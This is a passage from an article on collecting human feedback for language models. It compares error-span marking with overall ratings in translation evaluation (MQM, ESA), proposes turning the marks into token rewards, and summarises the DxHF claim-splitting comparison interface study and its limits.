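The ratings did better both times, though only slightly in the second group. These small differences are more convincing than they look, because the MQM scores are themselves sums of penalties, which should have favoured the summed marks. The ratings also ranked the translation systems better than the summed marks did. The rankings from the ratings agreed with the original annotations on 94.9% of the 78 pairs of systems, the same share as a new round of MQM by experienced annotators.

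Marking errors also seems to make annotators' ratings more accurate. The competition had also collected ratings from annotators who hadn't marked errors, and those ratings ranked the systems clearly less well. The annotators and instructions also differed, so marking may not explain all of the improvement.

These results show that a rating adds information that the marks lack, but they don't show that it captures organization or coherence. Annotators who have just listed a passage's errors may give those errors too much weight and overlook a dull but faultless text like "Ac". The tests compared evaluation methods, and nobody trained a model on the results.

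For training, a developer could turn the marks into token rewards and add whatever part of the overall rating they don't explain to the last token's reward. If the marks suggest a rating of 90 and the annotator gives 70, the last token would receive an additional −20. Ordinary credit assignment would then have to deal only with this remainder. Google's TranslateGemma already combines rewards for whole translations with rewards for marked spans, though programs supply both.

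There is plenty of data for such an experiment. According to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), professional translators used ESA on nearly 50,000 outputs in the 2024 translation competition. But the annotators worked quickly, and Popov and colleagues found that they had missed most of the errors in the English–Russian part.

### Reading in parts and judging once

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an interface for comparing two answers, also has people look at parts before judging the whole, but it collects only the final judgement. GPT-4 splits each answer into short claims. For example, a sentence about an actor who has written and directed two films becomes separate claims about writing and directing. The interface fades claims that have little to do with the question and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. People can return to the original text at any time before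 choosing the better answer.

In the main test, 160 people each made five choices with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side view. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it matched the dataset's preference label. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a statistically significant difference. Choices took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. Among the 138 people who weren't always completely certain, DxHF raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points.

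The study used only ten pairs of answers, so it is much better evidence about these readers than about other texts. It also excluded short answers, pairs of very different length and questions that needed special knowledge. "Correct" here means agreeing with an earlier annotator, who may also have read carelessly.

In a simulation, Shi and colleagues used a language model as the annotator and varied how consistently it chose the answer it had scored higher. Splitting the answers into claims helped at low consistency, but the benefit levelled off as consistency rose. They attribute this to the simulated annotator giving every claim equal weight. This suggests that adding up separate judgements can make up for careless reading but does not account for how much each claim matters, which a careful reader also considers.

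Shi and colleagues write that DxHF isn't well suited to judging coherence, tone or style. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims without reading the whole text, and so miss the overall impression. The drilling instruction, for example, splits into two claims that are both good advice, and DxHF's button for sorting claims by relevance could even put the warning first.

DxHF also discards information that a model could learn from. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six feedback interfaces, three of them for language models. All three, including DxHF, produce only preferences between whole answers. A person using DxHF may have found the one false claim that decided her choice, and saving that claim would take one more click.
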